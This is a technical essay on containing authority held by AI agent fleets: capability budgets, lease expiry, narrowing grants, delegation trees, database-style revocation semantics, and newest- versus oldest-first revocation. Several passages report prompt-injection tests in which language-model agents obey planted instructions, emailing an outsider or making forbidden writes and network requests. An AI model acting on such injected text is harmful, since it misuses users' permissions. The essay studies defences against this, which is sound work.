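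Refusing a new grant likewise leaves existing grants in place. Operating systems and cluster software work the same way. The Linux kernel's *Process Number Controller* caps how many processes a group may run. If an administrator sets the cap below the current number, the group cannot start another process, but the existing ones keep running. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas*, which limit what each team on a shared cluster may create, reject requests over the quota, but changing the quota does not affect existing resources.

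Those systems can often wait for the excess to disappear, since many programs finish by themselves. But a fleet whose grants have no end date may stay over budget indefinitely if it only refuses new requests, and it would be unable to issue even a read grant to an agent with urgent work.

A fleet can also exceed its budget when nobody has requested anything. An owner may lower the cap after an incident or revise the weights. Changing the example fleet's weights from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 3 and 9 turns 6 spare units into an overrun of 4. Discovering a hidden credential has a similar effect.

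A combination of grants can become dangerous while the total stays the same. Suppose the repository behind G7 held only public code when the operator issued the grant, and someone later adds customer records. Surapani and colleagues include such changes in sensitivity among the ways valid authority becomes excessive. In a controlled test, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system blocked both forbidden combinations. But an issuer that checks combinations only when an agent requests a grant would miss the one involving G7, because the agents already hold all its parts.

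### End grants whose purpose is over

Grants that remain after their task ends are the easiest to remove, since no work depends on them. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much unneeded authority agents hold by counting one unit for each permission available during a step that does not need it.

In a simple case, an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, and each step needs a different permission. If the agent holds all three permissions throughout, it has two it doesn't need at each of the three steps, for a total of 6 units. If it receives each permission when first needed and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission is also withdrawn after its step, the total is 0.

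Across 12 scripted workflows, the three policies averaged 26, 13 and 0 units. Permissions the agent had finished using accounted for 13 units under each of the first two policies, so issuing grants later removed only the exposure from permissions granted before they were needed. The third policy was guaranteed to average 0 because it read from the script when each permission was needed, and no workflow needed the same permission twice.

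Yu and colleagues also ran a small language model on an email task. After sending an approved message, the agent read a planted instruction to send another to an outsider. It sent the second message in all nine attacked runs where it kept its send permission, and in none of the three where the permission had expired. It completed the legitimate work in every run. The test covered one workflow and one model, so it shows that expiry can contain such an attack but not how often it would.

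Outside a scripted test, the operator needs some way to tell when a grant is no longer needed. The simplest is a lease that ends at a set time. Surapani and colleagues note that a token can outlast its task or expire in the middle of it. People also tire of approving renewals when leases are very short, and may respond by granting broad, lasting approval.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) limits a lease by the number of protected actions instead of by time. A lease for three payments would end after the third, however long the agent took. But an agent that stopped after two would keep its authority for one more payment, and the grant would still count towards the fleet's total, so a capability budget also needs a time limit.

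### Closing a grant when its subtask ends

The end of a subtask can be a more precise signal. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor between a coding agent and its tools. For each task, a written contract lists what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later, and which events end each extra grant.

In one task, the agent must carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. It starts with access to the first file and its tests, then requests access to the second. PORTICO issues handles, which are references that let the agent read and edit the second file during this grant. When the tests pass, the handles disappear from the agent's tool interface, and any attempt to reuse one fails.

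PORTICO accepts only trusted events, such as the result of a test it launched itself, a phase change in the workflow software, or a decision by an authenticated person. The agent's own account of its progress has no effect on the grant.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same times but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reuse a grant from the finished subtask, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts and the other version permitted all ten. In six further runs, a language model received a malicious instruction after its grant had closed. The version without revocation carried out all six forbidden actions, which included file writes, changes to version control and network requests, while PORTICO carried out none.

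The second version could not refuse a reused grant, so the split mostly confirms that the mechanism works. Closing the grants did not stop any of the ten tasks from being completed, which is more informative.

Closing grants did keep agents from finishing some tasks in a wider test on real software projects. Across 42 combinations of task and model, agents completed 31 with PORTICO and all 42 when they kept their grants. Santos-Grueiro attributes the difference to contracts that ended grants too early or had no trusted way to restore them, and to agents that did not ask again.

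Agents succeed much more often when they can request more access. In a suite of 37 coding tasks, agents limited to their starting permissions succeeded in 21% of runs. Agents that could request more succeeded in 87%, and those with full access in 97%.

This conflicts with a freeze on new grants, because an agent cannot get back a grant that closes too early during the freeze. The operator could reserve the grant's weight for a short period in case the agent needs it again, but the total would then fall more slowly.

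In the example fleet, closing finished grants could be enough. When the sub-agent completes its work on the repository, G6 and G7 can end, which frees 4 units and brings the total to exactly 20. A lack of use does not show that a grant is finished. The rollback grant, G3, has had no uses in 30 days, but its purpose lasts as long as the fleet deploys software.

### Narrow grants that are too broad

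If the sub-agent is still working, the operator can narrow G5 instead. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formal test for narrowing. The new grant may permit only effects that the old one permitted, and it must keep all the old obligations and conditions. If every grant in a chain passes this test against the one before it, the last grant can permit only effects that the first permitted. The check takes about 0.22 milliseconds per link in one implementation that the paper cites.

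Write access to the repository passes the test against administer access, and the sub-agent's write and read grants still fit within write access. Narrowing G5 to read would free 2 more units, but G6 would then permit more than the grant it came from.

The operator should replace G5 with the write grant in a single step, which the issuer should record as one change of −6. If the operator requests the write grant as a new permission, the freeze will block it because the fleet is already over budget. If the operator revokes G5 first, the orchestrator will lose access until the write grant is issued, and the grants derived from G5 may be revoked too.

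The software that enforces permissions also has to support changing them while an agent is running. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes narrowing as a basic operation. The agent continues from the same point with a strict subset of its permissions, and the change must reach every component that enforces them. In the paper's example, the narrowing lasts for a single tool call. An operator should not count this temporary narrowing as a reduction, because the agent regains its broader permissions when the call ends.

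Narrowing removes no grants, but it can still stop the fleet from doing some of its work. The orchestrator used G5 six times in 30 days, and the log should record whether any of those uses required administer rights. If they were all ordinary writes, the fleet loses nothing. If one changed the repository's access settings, the orchestrator will eventually need administer rights again. Restoring them even briefly would add 6 units and bring the total back to 24, so a person may have to make that change instead.

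Some useful narrowing doesn't lower the total. Restricting G4 to approved suppliers would make payments safer, but the grant would still weigh 3. Even so, it can be worth doing. In a prompt-injection test by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, a baseline that limited only how long a grant lasted and how many calls it allowed let eight calls through before the allowance ran out. Their full system, which also ties each grant to a particular action and resource, blocked all three malicious calls and completed the task.

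Hidden credentials can leave the fleet over budget even after a grant is narrowed. If the repository's tool server holds an unrestricted administrator token, narrowing G5 lowers the true total only from 32 to 26. Replacing that token with a read-only one would free another 8 units and bring the total to 18. If the token has to stay and no task is close to finishing, the fleet is still 6 units over budget, and the operator has to choose a grant to revoke.

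## Trace which grants depend on which

The register lists G5, G6 and G7 as separate rows, but the sub-agent has G6 and G7 only because the orchestrator, which holds G5, passed them on. If revoking G5 to clear the overrun also ends G6 and G7, the lost work is 12, but a flat list shows only the 6 for G5. If G6 and G7 stay, the sub-agent keeps writing on authority from an orchestrator that no longer has any. An operator using a flat list may also count G6 twice by adding its 3 units to the 13 from G5's cascade, which already includes them.

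Each grant's record therefore needs one more field for its parent, the grant it was derived from. These fields link the records into a delegation tree. In the example fleet, G6 and G7 were derived from G5, and the other five grants came directly from the owner. A derived grant is always newer than its parent, so revoking the newest grants first avoids cascades.

### Derivation trees in operating systems

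seL4-style kernels record every capability they issue in a capability derivation tree. *safeL4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2027) describes one in a small kernel written in Rust. If program A shares a resource with program B, and B shares it with program C, the kernel puts B's node under A's and C's under B's. It never gives a derived capability more rights than its parent, and every capability traces back to one that the kernel created when the machine started.

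If A revokes B's capability, the kernel deletes B's node and everything below it, so C loses access too. B still has its token, but its next call fails because the token no longer leads to anything. This works because programs never hold a direct reference to the resource. The kernel opens the reference for a single call and then closes it.

The effect of revoking a derived capability on the total depends on what access the parent kept. *Tyche* (Ghosn, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a security monitor that divides a machine's memory among programs. A program can alias a region, which gives the recipient access without removing the parent's, or carve it out, which also removes the parent's access. In the paper's example, a program carves region r2 out of r0, and the recipient derives r3 and r4 from r2. Revoking r2 also removes r3 and r4, and it returns the whole range to r0's owner.

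In the example fleet, the orchestrator delegates write access by copying it to the sub-agent, so revoking the sub-agent's grant, G6, frees 3 units. If the orchestrator had transferred its own access instead, revoking G6 would return that access to the orchestrator and the fleet's total would not change.

Tyche also lets a sender mark a region as vital, so that the monitor shuts down the recipient if it loses the region. An agent fleet could use the same idea. If an agent reads test results before deploying software, and a cascade removes its access to the results, stopping the agent is safer than letting it deploy without them.

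### Subtrees of agent permissions

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies the derivation tree to AI agents. Each capability has at most one parent, and revoking a capability marks every capability below it as revoked. A monitor outside the language model also checks all of a capability's ancestors before each action that moves data, so a worker that resumes after someone has cancelled the orchestrator's task cannot continue.

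In five test workflows, Tran-Truong and colleagues cancelled the orchestrator's task and then had its worker attempt a transmission that would otherwise have been legitimate. DelegateGuard refused all five attempts, while a fixed list of allowed destinations let all five through because it has no record of who authorised the worker. In a more informative test, the researchers deliberately added an outside destination to the starting grant. Of 45 attacks, 30 succeeded, but the 15 that relied on revoked authority still failed, so the ancestor check still worked even though the original grant was too broad. The check takes only one to two microseconds per decision.

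A cascade can reach grants that the operator meant to protect. Suppose the agent holding the software deployment grant (G2) had delegated the rollback grant (G3) to another agent. Protecting G3 alone would not be enough, because revoking G2 would either remove G3 or leave it without a source. The operator could also protect G2, but that leaves less to revoke. Having the owner issue every protected grant directly is simpler.

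### Revocation as if the grant had never been made

Fifty years ago, database designers had to deal with grants that have several sources. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes System R, an IBM database in which the creator of a table could give others privileges and let them pass those privileges on. Griffiths and Wade defined revoking a grant as leaving the system in the state it would have reached if nobody had made that grant.

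In their example, A, B and C each give user X some privileges on a table, and X passes privileges on to Y.

| Time | From | To | Privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A | X | Read, insert |
| 20 | B | X | Read, delete |
| 25 | X | Y | Read, insert, delete |
| 30 | C | X | Read, delete |

At time 35, B revokes everything it gave X. X still has all three privileges, since A gave it read and insert, and C gave it read and delete. Y keeps read and insert but loses delete, because only B had given X delete when X passed it on to Y at time 25. For each privilege, the algorithm finds the earliest remaining grant to X and revokes any grants of that privilege that X made before then. It repeats this step for everyone who loses a privilege.

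The grant times also reveal circular support. Suppose A authorises X, X authorises Y, Y authorises X, and X then authorises Z. When A revokes its grant, X still holds one from Y. But X authorised Y before Y authorised X, so the algorithm revokes X's grant to Y, then Y's grant to X, and finally X's grant to Z. Without this check, two agents could keep each other authorised after their owner had revoked the grant they both depended on.

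Fagin (1978), in *On an Authorization Mechanism*, showed that the original design could deny people privileges they should have. System R kept at most one grant of each type between the same two users. Suppose X authorises Y at time 20, receives the privilege from a second source at time 30, and authorises Y again at time 40. The system discards the later grant as a duplicate. If X's first source then revokes its grant, the system also revokes X's grant from time 20, and Y loses access even though X was entitled to authorise Y at time 40. Fagin corrected this by keeping both grants, and he proved that the modified mechanism is correct. An agent register that overwrites repeated grants would have the same fault.

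Later database systems kept the mechanism essentially unchanged, according to *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides. It offered only cascading revocation until Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia proposed a form that leaves in place the grants the recipient has made to others, in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (1997).

### Propagation, dominance and resilience

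In 2001, Hagström and colleagues classified database revocation schemes by three binary choices, which gives eight schemes. Cramer and Casini explain these choices in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* and criticise how Hagström and colleagues defined the schemes.

**Propagation** is the choice between a local revocation, which affects only the agent it targets, and a global one, which also affects the grants that agent passed on. Cramer and Casini give the example of an employee who moves to another job and should lose access, though the people they authorised can keep theirs. If the employee had abused the access, every grant they made would be suspect.

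Revoking G5 globally leaves the example fleet at 11. Revoking it locally leaves 15, provided the owner re-roots G6 and G7 by making them depend on the owner directly. Both results are well under the budget of 20, but local revocation causes 6 in lost work instead of 12. Local revocation is the better default because exceeding the budget isn't evidence that the orchestrator has misbehaved. Global revocation makes more sense if the operator suspects that someone has hijacked the orchestrator, because the attacker may have chosen who received G6 and G7. Re-rooting also makes the owner responsible for ending the sub-agent's access when its work is done, since no agent will do so.

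**Dominance** is whether a revocation also overrides grants that other people made to the same agent. A weak revocation leaves those grants in place, and a strong one overrides them. In the original classification, a strong revocation overrides only grants from people whose own authority depends on the revoker. Cramer and Casini treat that as a middle option and add a stronger one that overrides everybody's grants.

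Suppose the owner of the example fleet also gives the sub-agent direct write access to the repository. This doesn't let the sub-agent do anything new, so the register should show G6 as one grant with two sources and count its 3 units once. If the orchestrator then withdraws its delegation with a weak revocation, the sub-agent can still write and the total stays at 24. An operator who subtracts 3 units will think the fleet is closer to its budget than it is. The owner can always override the orchestrator, because every chain of delegation starts with the owner.

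**Resilience** determines whether a revocation lasts. A non-resilient revocation deletes the grant, but someone else can issue it again, while a resilient one adds a denial that blocks new grants until someone lifts it.

Deleting G6 alone brings the total to 21, which is 1 over budget, and the orchestrator could use its administer grant to issue G6 again. A freeze on new grants prevents this while it lasts. Suppose the operator deletes G6 and G8 to reach 20, lifts the freeze, and later ends the payments grant, G4. The total is then 17, and the orchestrator can restore G6 without exceeding the budget, since that brings the total back to exactly 20. A standing denial is worth adding when the operator had a reason besides the budget to remove the grant, such as a forbidden combination.

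Letting every agent issue denials makes access hard to compute. In *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues studied denials that override the grants of anyone further down the same chain. They found that two earlier definitions could give a user access even though every chain leading to that user included someone who had denied it. A safe definition prevents this but makes deciding who has access NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. If the users form a tree, the time needed grows only with the square of the problem's size. An operator can avoid most of the difficulty by letting only the owner issue denials, since a denial from the top of every chain doesn't have to be compared with the others.

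### When two acts come close together

Cramer and Casini object that some of the eight schemes give different results depending on which of two nearly simultaneous acts comes first. In their first example, user A has authorised both B and C. B is about to authorise C as well, while A is about to revoke B's rights with a strong, global, non-resilient revocation.

If A revokes B's access before B grants access to C, B loses its access and C keeps what A gave it. If B makes the grant first, A's revocation follows it to C, and C loses all its access, including what A gave it, so the extra grant leaves C worse off. If each read grant weighs 1 unit, 1 unit remains in the first case and none in the second.

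Cramer and Casini argue that the order should not matter here. A strong revocation is supposed to differ from a weak one only when someone else has also authorised B, and nobody else has. A weak revocation would not have affected C in either order.

Re-rooting can go wrong in a similar way. In their second example, the owner authorises A, A authorises B, and B authorises C. The owner removes B with a strong, local, resilient revocation, intending to spare C, at about the same time as A deletes its own grant to B. If the owner acts first, C's access moves to the owner and survives. If A acts first, C loses access before the owner can re-root its grant. The same conflict could easily arise in an agent fleet during an overrun, when the owner's software and an orchestrator are both trying to reduce a sub-agent's permissions.

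Repairing each case separately might leave others undiscovered, so Cramer and Casini borrow a method from social choice theory, the study of voting rules. They write down general requirements, called postulates, and check whole schemes against them:

- **Locality:** a local revocation changes access only for the user it targets.
- **Resilience indifference:** a resilient and a non-resilient revocation have the same effect until someone makes another grant.
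- **Access from revocation:** no revocation gives anyone more access, unless it removes someone's right to perform strong revocations.
- **Timing indifference:** swapping two neighbouring acts changes the outcome only where the type of revocation makes timing relevant. A local revocation, for example, preserves the grants its target has already made, so it matters whether the target acted before it or after it.

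Hagström and colleagues defined their schemes in two versions, one where permissions override denials and one where denials override permissions. The first satisfies every postulate except timing indifference, and the second also fails resilience indifference. The System R rule is also sensitive to timing. Y lost the delete privilege because X received it from C at time 30, just after passing it to Y. If X had received it from C before passing it on, Y would have kept it.

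Cramer and Casini then build a framework that satisfies all four postulates. For a local revocation, it replaces the revoked user in the chain with a bridge, which cannot act. In the example fleet, G6 and G7 would depend on a bridge instead of the orchestrator. The bridge should have zero weight, because no agent can use it. It also records that the orchestrator originally issued both grants. If the operator later finds that the orchestrator was hijacked and revokes it globally, the revocation reaches the bridge and ends G6 and G7. Making them ordinary grants from the owner would have erased their link to the orchestrator.

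The postulates concern who has access, and none of them limits how much a revocation removes. A cascade that removes 13 units to clear an overrun of 4 can satisfy them all.

### Grants with more than one source

Agents often work for several orchestrators at once. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent should stay authorised as long as at least one valid path connects it to a trusted root, such as the owner. If someone withdraws the delegation e from the delegation graph G, the agents that should lose authority are

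T(e) = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

where reach(G) is the set of agents that can be reached from a root. A path counts only if every delegation on it is still in force. Hagström and colleagues left out that condition when they defined independence, so a chain that was already blocked could still count as support.

Liu and colleagues recorded 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows, and 13 included an agent with more than one parent. They then withdrew delegations one at a time and compared the path rule with a cascade that removes the receiving agent and everything below it. In 320 cases where the agent had another parent, the path rule always kept the agent and the cascade always removed it.

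Those two figures follow from the definitions, so measurements of how often the difference matters are more useful. Across 1,960 withdrawals, the cascade removed exactly the right agents only 35.7% of the time. A cascade confined to one organisation's records was right 49.0% of the time, and it left some agents wrongly authorised in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed into another organisation. The workflows were controlled examples, so real fleets may differ. On 18 graphs without loops that Liu and colleagues extracted from public LangGraph applications, the cascade gave the wrong answer for 54.9% of the delegations.

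DelegateGuard's cascade would do less damage than you would expect from these figures, because its tree links capabilities instead of agents. An agent working for two orchestrators can hold a separate capability from each, and revoking one leaves the other usable. The agent must use the right capability for each task, and anything it delegates further depends on only one source.

Grants with two sources also make it harder to calculate how much a revocation will reduce an overrun. Suppose again that both the owner and the orchestrator have authorised G6. Withdrawing only one authorisation frees nothing, but withdrawing both frees 3 units. A rule that scores withdrawals one at a time would give each a score of zero and might never select either. Revoking G5 under the path rule would now free 10 units instead of 13, since G7 would end but G6 would survive.

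Liu and colleagues tested this effect on 39,991 sets of two to four delegations in randomly generated graphs. In about 21% of cases, working out each withdrawal separately and combining the results missed agents that should have lost authority. The operator should therefore remove the whole proposed set from a copy of the graph and recalculate what remains. This is quick, as finding the affected agents in a graph of 2,000 took about 2 milliseconds.

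The path rule does not suit a grant that needs several approvals. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, handle these cases by recording each set of sources that is just enough to justify a grant. If either the owner or the orchestrator can authorise G6, the sets are {owner} and {orchestrator}. If payments need approval from both finance and operations, there is one set, {finance, operations}, and losing either approval ends the grant. If any two of three managers can approve, there are three sets of two, and one set still justifies the grant if a manager withdraws.

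Zhu and Wang also require the system to record which set a grant is currently using. When a source in that set is revoked, the grant continues only if the system switches it, in one step, to a set that excludes the revoked source. Otherwise a shared agent could keep using the revoked authority because its other source keeps the grant active. The new source must also be sufficient by itself. If the owner had given the sub-agent only read access, that access could not support G6, and the sub-agent would have to stop writing.

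Sometimes a grant should end even though another source could support it. Griffiths and Wade describe a manager who gives X a privilege so that X can pass it to Y. When the manager withdraws it, Y should lose access, even if other people have given X the same privilege. They let grantors label such a grant. Revoking the grant then removes everything X passed on under that label, unless X has the same labelled grant from an independent source. An orchestrator could label the permissions it delegates for one task, so that they end with the task even if the sub-agent's parent has similar permissions for other work.

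## Revoke by age: newest first or oldest first

The register holds an issue date for every grant, so an operator can rank grants by age without collecting more data. Newest-first, or last in, first out (LIFO), revokes grants one at a time, starting with the most recent, until the fleet is back within budget. Oldest-first, or first in, first out (FIFO), does the same in the reverse order.

### Both orders on the example fleet

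Suppose refusing, expiring and narrowing have not helped, so the example fleet still weighs 24 against a budget of 20. Under newest-first, the operator revokes G8 (reading the web), G7 (reading the repository) and G6 (writing to it). The total falls to 19, and the lost work comes to 7.

The operator did not have to revoke G7, since G8 and G6 alone free 4 units. But if the operator routinely reversed such unneeded revocations, a larger overrun would no longer just add to the list of revoked grants. For an overrun of 2 units, the operator would revoke G8 and G7. For an overrun of 3, the operator would revoke all three grants, have 2 units to spare, and restore G8 and G7, leaving only G6 revoked.

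Oldest-first revocation starts with G1, the fleet's ability to read the audit log. Revoking G2 (deployment) next brings the total to exactly 20. If the operator exempts the protected set, oldest-first revokes G2 and G4 (payments) instead. This brings the total to 18 and loses 13 in value, half the value of all the fleet's unprotected grants.

The gap widens if the owner also lowers the budget to 17, which makes the overrun 7:

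| Overrun | Order | Revoked | Total left | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Newest-first | G8, G7, G6 | 19 | 7 |
| 4 | Oldest-first, nothing protected | G1, G2 | 20 | 8, plus the audit log |
| 4 | Oldest-first | G2, G4 | 18 | 13 |
| 7 | Newest-first | G8, G7, G6, G5 | 10 | 13 |
| 7 | Oldest-first | G2, G4, G5, and with it G6 and G7 | 5 | 25 |

In the last row, revoking G2 and G4 leaves the fleet 1 unit over budget. The next grant in line is the orchestrator's administer grant, and its cascade removes 13 units, leaving only the protected grants and G8. The non-cascading revocation that Bertino and colleagues proposed would keep G6 and G7, for a total of 9 and a loss of 19.

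Newest-first revocation also needs a protected set, because it would otherwise revoke G3 (rollback) before G2 (deployment). If an operator adds monitoring after an incident, the monitoring grants are also the newest in the fleet, so they would be revoked first.

### Why newest-first avoids cascades

Newest-first never causes a cascade if three conditions hold:

1. Every derived grant has a later date than the grant it came from.
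2. A grant's date never changes.
3. No exempt grant derives from one that the operator may revoke.

To see why, suppose the operator revokes a grant P while a grant C, derived from P, is still in force. By the first two conditions, C is newer than P. Since P is not exempt, the third condition means that C isn't either. But newest-first always revokes the newest available grant, so the operator would have revoked C before P. The same argument covers longer chains, because each derived grant is newer than the one it came from. Newest-first therefore revokes all the grants derived from a grant before the grant itself.

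Revoking the oldest permissions first is worse for the operator. A source permission is older than every permission derived from it, so the operator always reaches the top of a delegation tree before its branches.

This difference affects how well a holder can predict when its grant will be revoked. Under newest-first, a grant is safe until the overrun exceeds the combined weight of all newer unprotected grants, which is 14 for G4. Under oldest-first, G6 is revoked with G5 as soon as the overrun exceeds 6, but the sub-agent would have to know the delegation tree to predict this. Otherwise, it might add up the older unprotected grants and conclude that G6 is safe up to an overrun of 15.

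Renewal can invalidate the proof. Suppose G5 is a lease, and the orchestrator renews it after the owner has issued G8. If the issuer records the renewal as a new date, G5 becomes the newest grant in the fleet, so newest-first revokes it first. G6 and G7 are revoked with it, the total drops to 11, and the lost work rises from 7 to 12. Narrowing a grant has the same effect if the issuer dates the weaker replacement from the day of the change.

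The remedy is to record both an issue date and an expiry date for each grant. Renewal should change only the expiry date, and a narrowed grant should inherit the issue date of the grant it replaces.

Grants with several sources need similar care. Suppose a second orchestrator receives its own write grant, G9, and uses it to authorise the sub-agent's writing as well. If G5 then ends, G6 depends only on G9, which is newer, so newest-first will revoke G9 first and end G6 with it. Griffiths and Wade recorded each delegation separately with its own time, which avoids the problem. An operator whose register merges the two delegations into one row should date that row by the delegation that still supports it.

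### The other meaning of LIFO

Engineers who run overloaded servers use "LIFO" to mean nearly the opposite of newest-first revocation, so an operator who follows their advice can revoke the wrong permissions first. *Fail at Scale* (Maurer, 2015) describes how Facebook's servers handled overload. They normally answered requests in order of arrival, but when a queue began to form, they switched to "adaptive LIFO" and answered the newest request first.

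A second rule normally let requests wait up to 100 milliseconds, but lowered the limit to 5 milliseconds if the queue had not emptied during the previous 100 milliseconds. New requests were likely to be answered within the limit, while older ones timed out.

Facebook's adaptive LIFO ("last in, first out") answers the newest requests first, at the expense of the oldest. The revocation order that resembles it is oldest-first, because that order also favors the newest grants. Revoking grants on a "last in, first out" basis would have the opposite effect, since the operator would remove the newest grants first.

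Facebook had good reason to favour new requests, because the person who made an old one may have given up waiting, and answering it would then waste work. This reason applies poorly to grants because a grant, unlike a queued request, may have been useful every day since it was issued. In the example fleet, G2 is the oldest unprotected grant, and agents used it 40 times in the past 30 days. Some old grants are no longer needed, but a closed task or a departed owner is better evidence of that than the grant's age.

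### When revoked grants come back

So far, each revocation has been a single pass down a fixed list. The orders behave differently when agents request revoked grants again and the issuer revokes other grants to make room.

Operating systems face the same situation with memory. A computer divides a program's data into blocks called pages and keeps some of them in a limited number of fast slots. When the program needs a page that isn't in a slot (a miss), the computer loads it, discarding another page if the slots are full. For a fleet, a page corresponds to a grant, the slots to the budget, and a miss to an agent having to request a grant it doesn't hold. The evidence below is about memory, so it applies to permissions only by analogy.

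Adding memory slots usually reduces misses, but it can increase them if the computer always discards the page it loaded earliest. Belady, Nelson and Shedler reported this effect in *An anomaly in space-time characteristics of certain programs* (1969), and engineers now call it Belady's anomaly. In *FIFO anomaly is unbounded*, Fornai and Iványi (2010) work through the standard example, in which a program requests pages in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Three slots give 9 misses and four slots give 10.

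The extra slot causes more misses because it changes which pages are oldest when page 5 arrives. With three slots, the computer has already discarded and reloaded pages 1 and 2, so they count as recent and the next requests for them succeed. With four slots, they have never left, so they are the oldest. The computer discards page 1 just before the program requests it, then does the same with page 2, and all of the last six requests miss.

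UCSD's course notes *Stack Page Replacement Policies* (2002) trace the fault to a ranking that depends on the number of slots. Stack algorithms don't have this fault. *An Associativity Threshold Phenomenon in Set-Associative Caches* (2023) defines them as algorithms that keep everything in a memory one slot larger that they would keep in the smaller one. The larger memory therefore never misses a page that the smaller one has.

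The UCSD notes leave students to work out whether LIFO is a stack algorithm. It is, provided the computer never discards the page it has just loaded. With k slots, the first k − 1 pages to arrive stay for good, and the last slot holds the most recently requested page outside that group. Adding a slot makes one more early page permanent. The page in the smaller memory's last slot is either that early page or the most recently requested page outside the enlarged group, so the larger memory holds it too.

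Oldest-first can also avoid the anomaly if a restored item keeps the date on which it first arrived, because its rank then no longer depends on the number of slots. Running all three versions on the same sequence gives these counts:

| Rule | Misses with 3 slots | Misses with 4 slots |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest-first, new date on return | 9 | 10 |
| Oldest-first, first date kept | 10 | 7 |
| Newest-first | 8 | 7 |

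All of this assumes items of equal size, but grants have different weights. When weights differ, a larger budget can cause more misses under newest-first too. Suppose agents request an administer grant (weight 9), a read grant (1), a write grant (3) and then the read grant again, and the issuer makes room by revoking the newest grant already held. With a budget of 9, the issuer revokes the administer grant to fit the read grant, the write grant fits beside it, and the read grant is still held when agents request it again, so there are 3 misses. With a budget of 10, the administer and read grants fit together, but the issuer has to revoke both to fit the write grant. The second read request then misses as well, for a total of 4.

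Fornai and Iványi proved that there is no upper limit on the ratio of the larger memory's misses to the smaller one's. Belady and colleagues had suspected that this ratio could never exceed 2, which Fornai and Iványi first disproved with an example using seven memory pages, where the ratio between six slots and five approaches 3. Belady and colleagues had also shown that the anomaly can occur only if the larger memory has fewer than 2m − 1 slots, where m is the number in the smaller. For example, a memory with three slots can have more misses after gaining one slot, but not after gaining two.

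Estimates of how often Belady's anomaly occurs depend on how researchers count. McMaster, Sambasivam and Anderson (2009), in *How Anomalous Is Belady's Anomaly?*, generated random request sequences and found the anomaly in up to 58.6% of them under oldest-first. They checked each sequence at every memory size, which gave the anomaly many chances to appear. Their follow-up, *A Probability Model for Belady's Anomaly*, reported at most 869 anomalies per 1,000 sequences for programs with 100 pages. That averages below 1% for each of the 99 one-page increases in memory, although most cases fell where memory held 70–90% of the program. Agents working on related tasks do not make random requests, so the rate for a fleet could be higher or lower.

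An operator can avoid this cycle by refusing new grants at the cap, because the issuer then never revokes one grant to make room for another. If the operator allows such swaps, they should not promise agents that a larger budget will mean fewer interruptions.

### Settled work and incumbency

The main argument for revoking the newest permissions first is that people and agents have had less time to build work around them. A recent grant is also often what pushed the fleet over its budget, as G6 did here, so revoking it undoes that change. AWS's *Configure termination policies for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* describes both orders for shutting down rented servers and recommends newest-first for a trial configuration that the customer does not intend to keep.

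The cluster software Kubernetes long used newest-first to choose which identical copies of a program to shut down, on the assumption that newer copies serve fewer clients. *KEP-2185* (2020), a Kubernetes design proposal, describes how this went wrong. In its example, a program's copies are spread evenly over two groups of machines, each of which can fail as a unit. The operator adds a third group and increases the number of copies by half, and all the new copies go there. When the operator later returns to the original number, newest-first empties the third group, and the same thing happens each time the cycle is repeated.

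A fleet could have the same problem if its owner recently set up a new team of agents. The team's grants would all have similar dates, so revoking the newest first after a moderate overrun could leave the team unable to do anything while older teams lost nothing.

Kubernetes solved its problem by comparing ages less precisely. It now rounds them down on a logarithmic scale and chooses pseudo-randomly among copies in the youngest group. A fleet that copied this directly would lose its protection against cascades. If each group spans a factor of ten, a parent grant issued 40 days ago and a derived grant issued 12 days ago can land in the same group, and the parent may be chosen first. The operator can prevent that by choosing only among grants that have no others derived from them. Random choice also makes it harder for a holder to tell when its grant is next.

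Another objection is that how recently a permission was granted may be unrelated to how much disruption revoking it would cause. Kubernetes' *KEP-2255* (2021) makes this point about copies of an application, and lets the application mark which copies would be least disruptive to remove. For example, a permission granted this morning to repair a broken service may be the one the fleet needs most.

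Newest-first also favours agents that collect grants early. Their grants are safe, even if no one still needs them, as long as revoking newer ones is enough to clear each overrun. In the memory example with three slots, pages 1 and 2 never leave, while pages 3, 4 and 5 keep displacing one another from the third slot. Similarly, a fleet that often exceeds its budget could end up with old grants that are never revoked and newer agents that rarely hold a permission long enough to finish anything.

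### Stale authority and rotation

Revoking the oldest grants first deals with incumbency directly, since every grant moves up the list as it ages. An old grant also rests on an old decision, and since then the repository's data may have changed and the person who approved the access may have left. AWS recommends oldest-first for a related purpose, gradually replacing servers of an outdated type.

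GitHub already revokes access tokens oldest first. According to its *Token expiration and revocation*, an application may hold ten tokens for the same user and set of permissions, and when it creates another, GitHub revokes the oldest. This does little harm because the tokens are interchangeable, and an application that has just received a new one probably no longer needs the oldest. An application that requests more than ten tokens in an hour may be stuck in a loop, so GitHub asks the user to authorise it again instead of revoking the oldest one.

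Revoking the oldest first causes more trouble when the old credential is still in use. According to *Using OAuth 2.0 to Access Google APIs*, Google allows each combination of user account and application 100 refresh tokens, which let the application renew its access. Issuing another invalidates the oldest "without warning". *Google Account Token Limitations*, a help page from the online form company Formstack, explains how this affects its customers. Each form connected to a Google service uses a token, so the 101st connection stops the first from working, even if the owner of the first form has changed nothing. Google exempts service accounts, which belong to software rather than a person, so they are much like a protected set.

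The grants in the example fleet resemble Formstack's connections more than GitHub's spare tokens. Each grant permits something different, and the oldest ones support the fleet's most valuable work.

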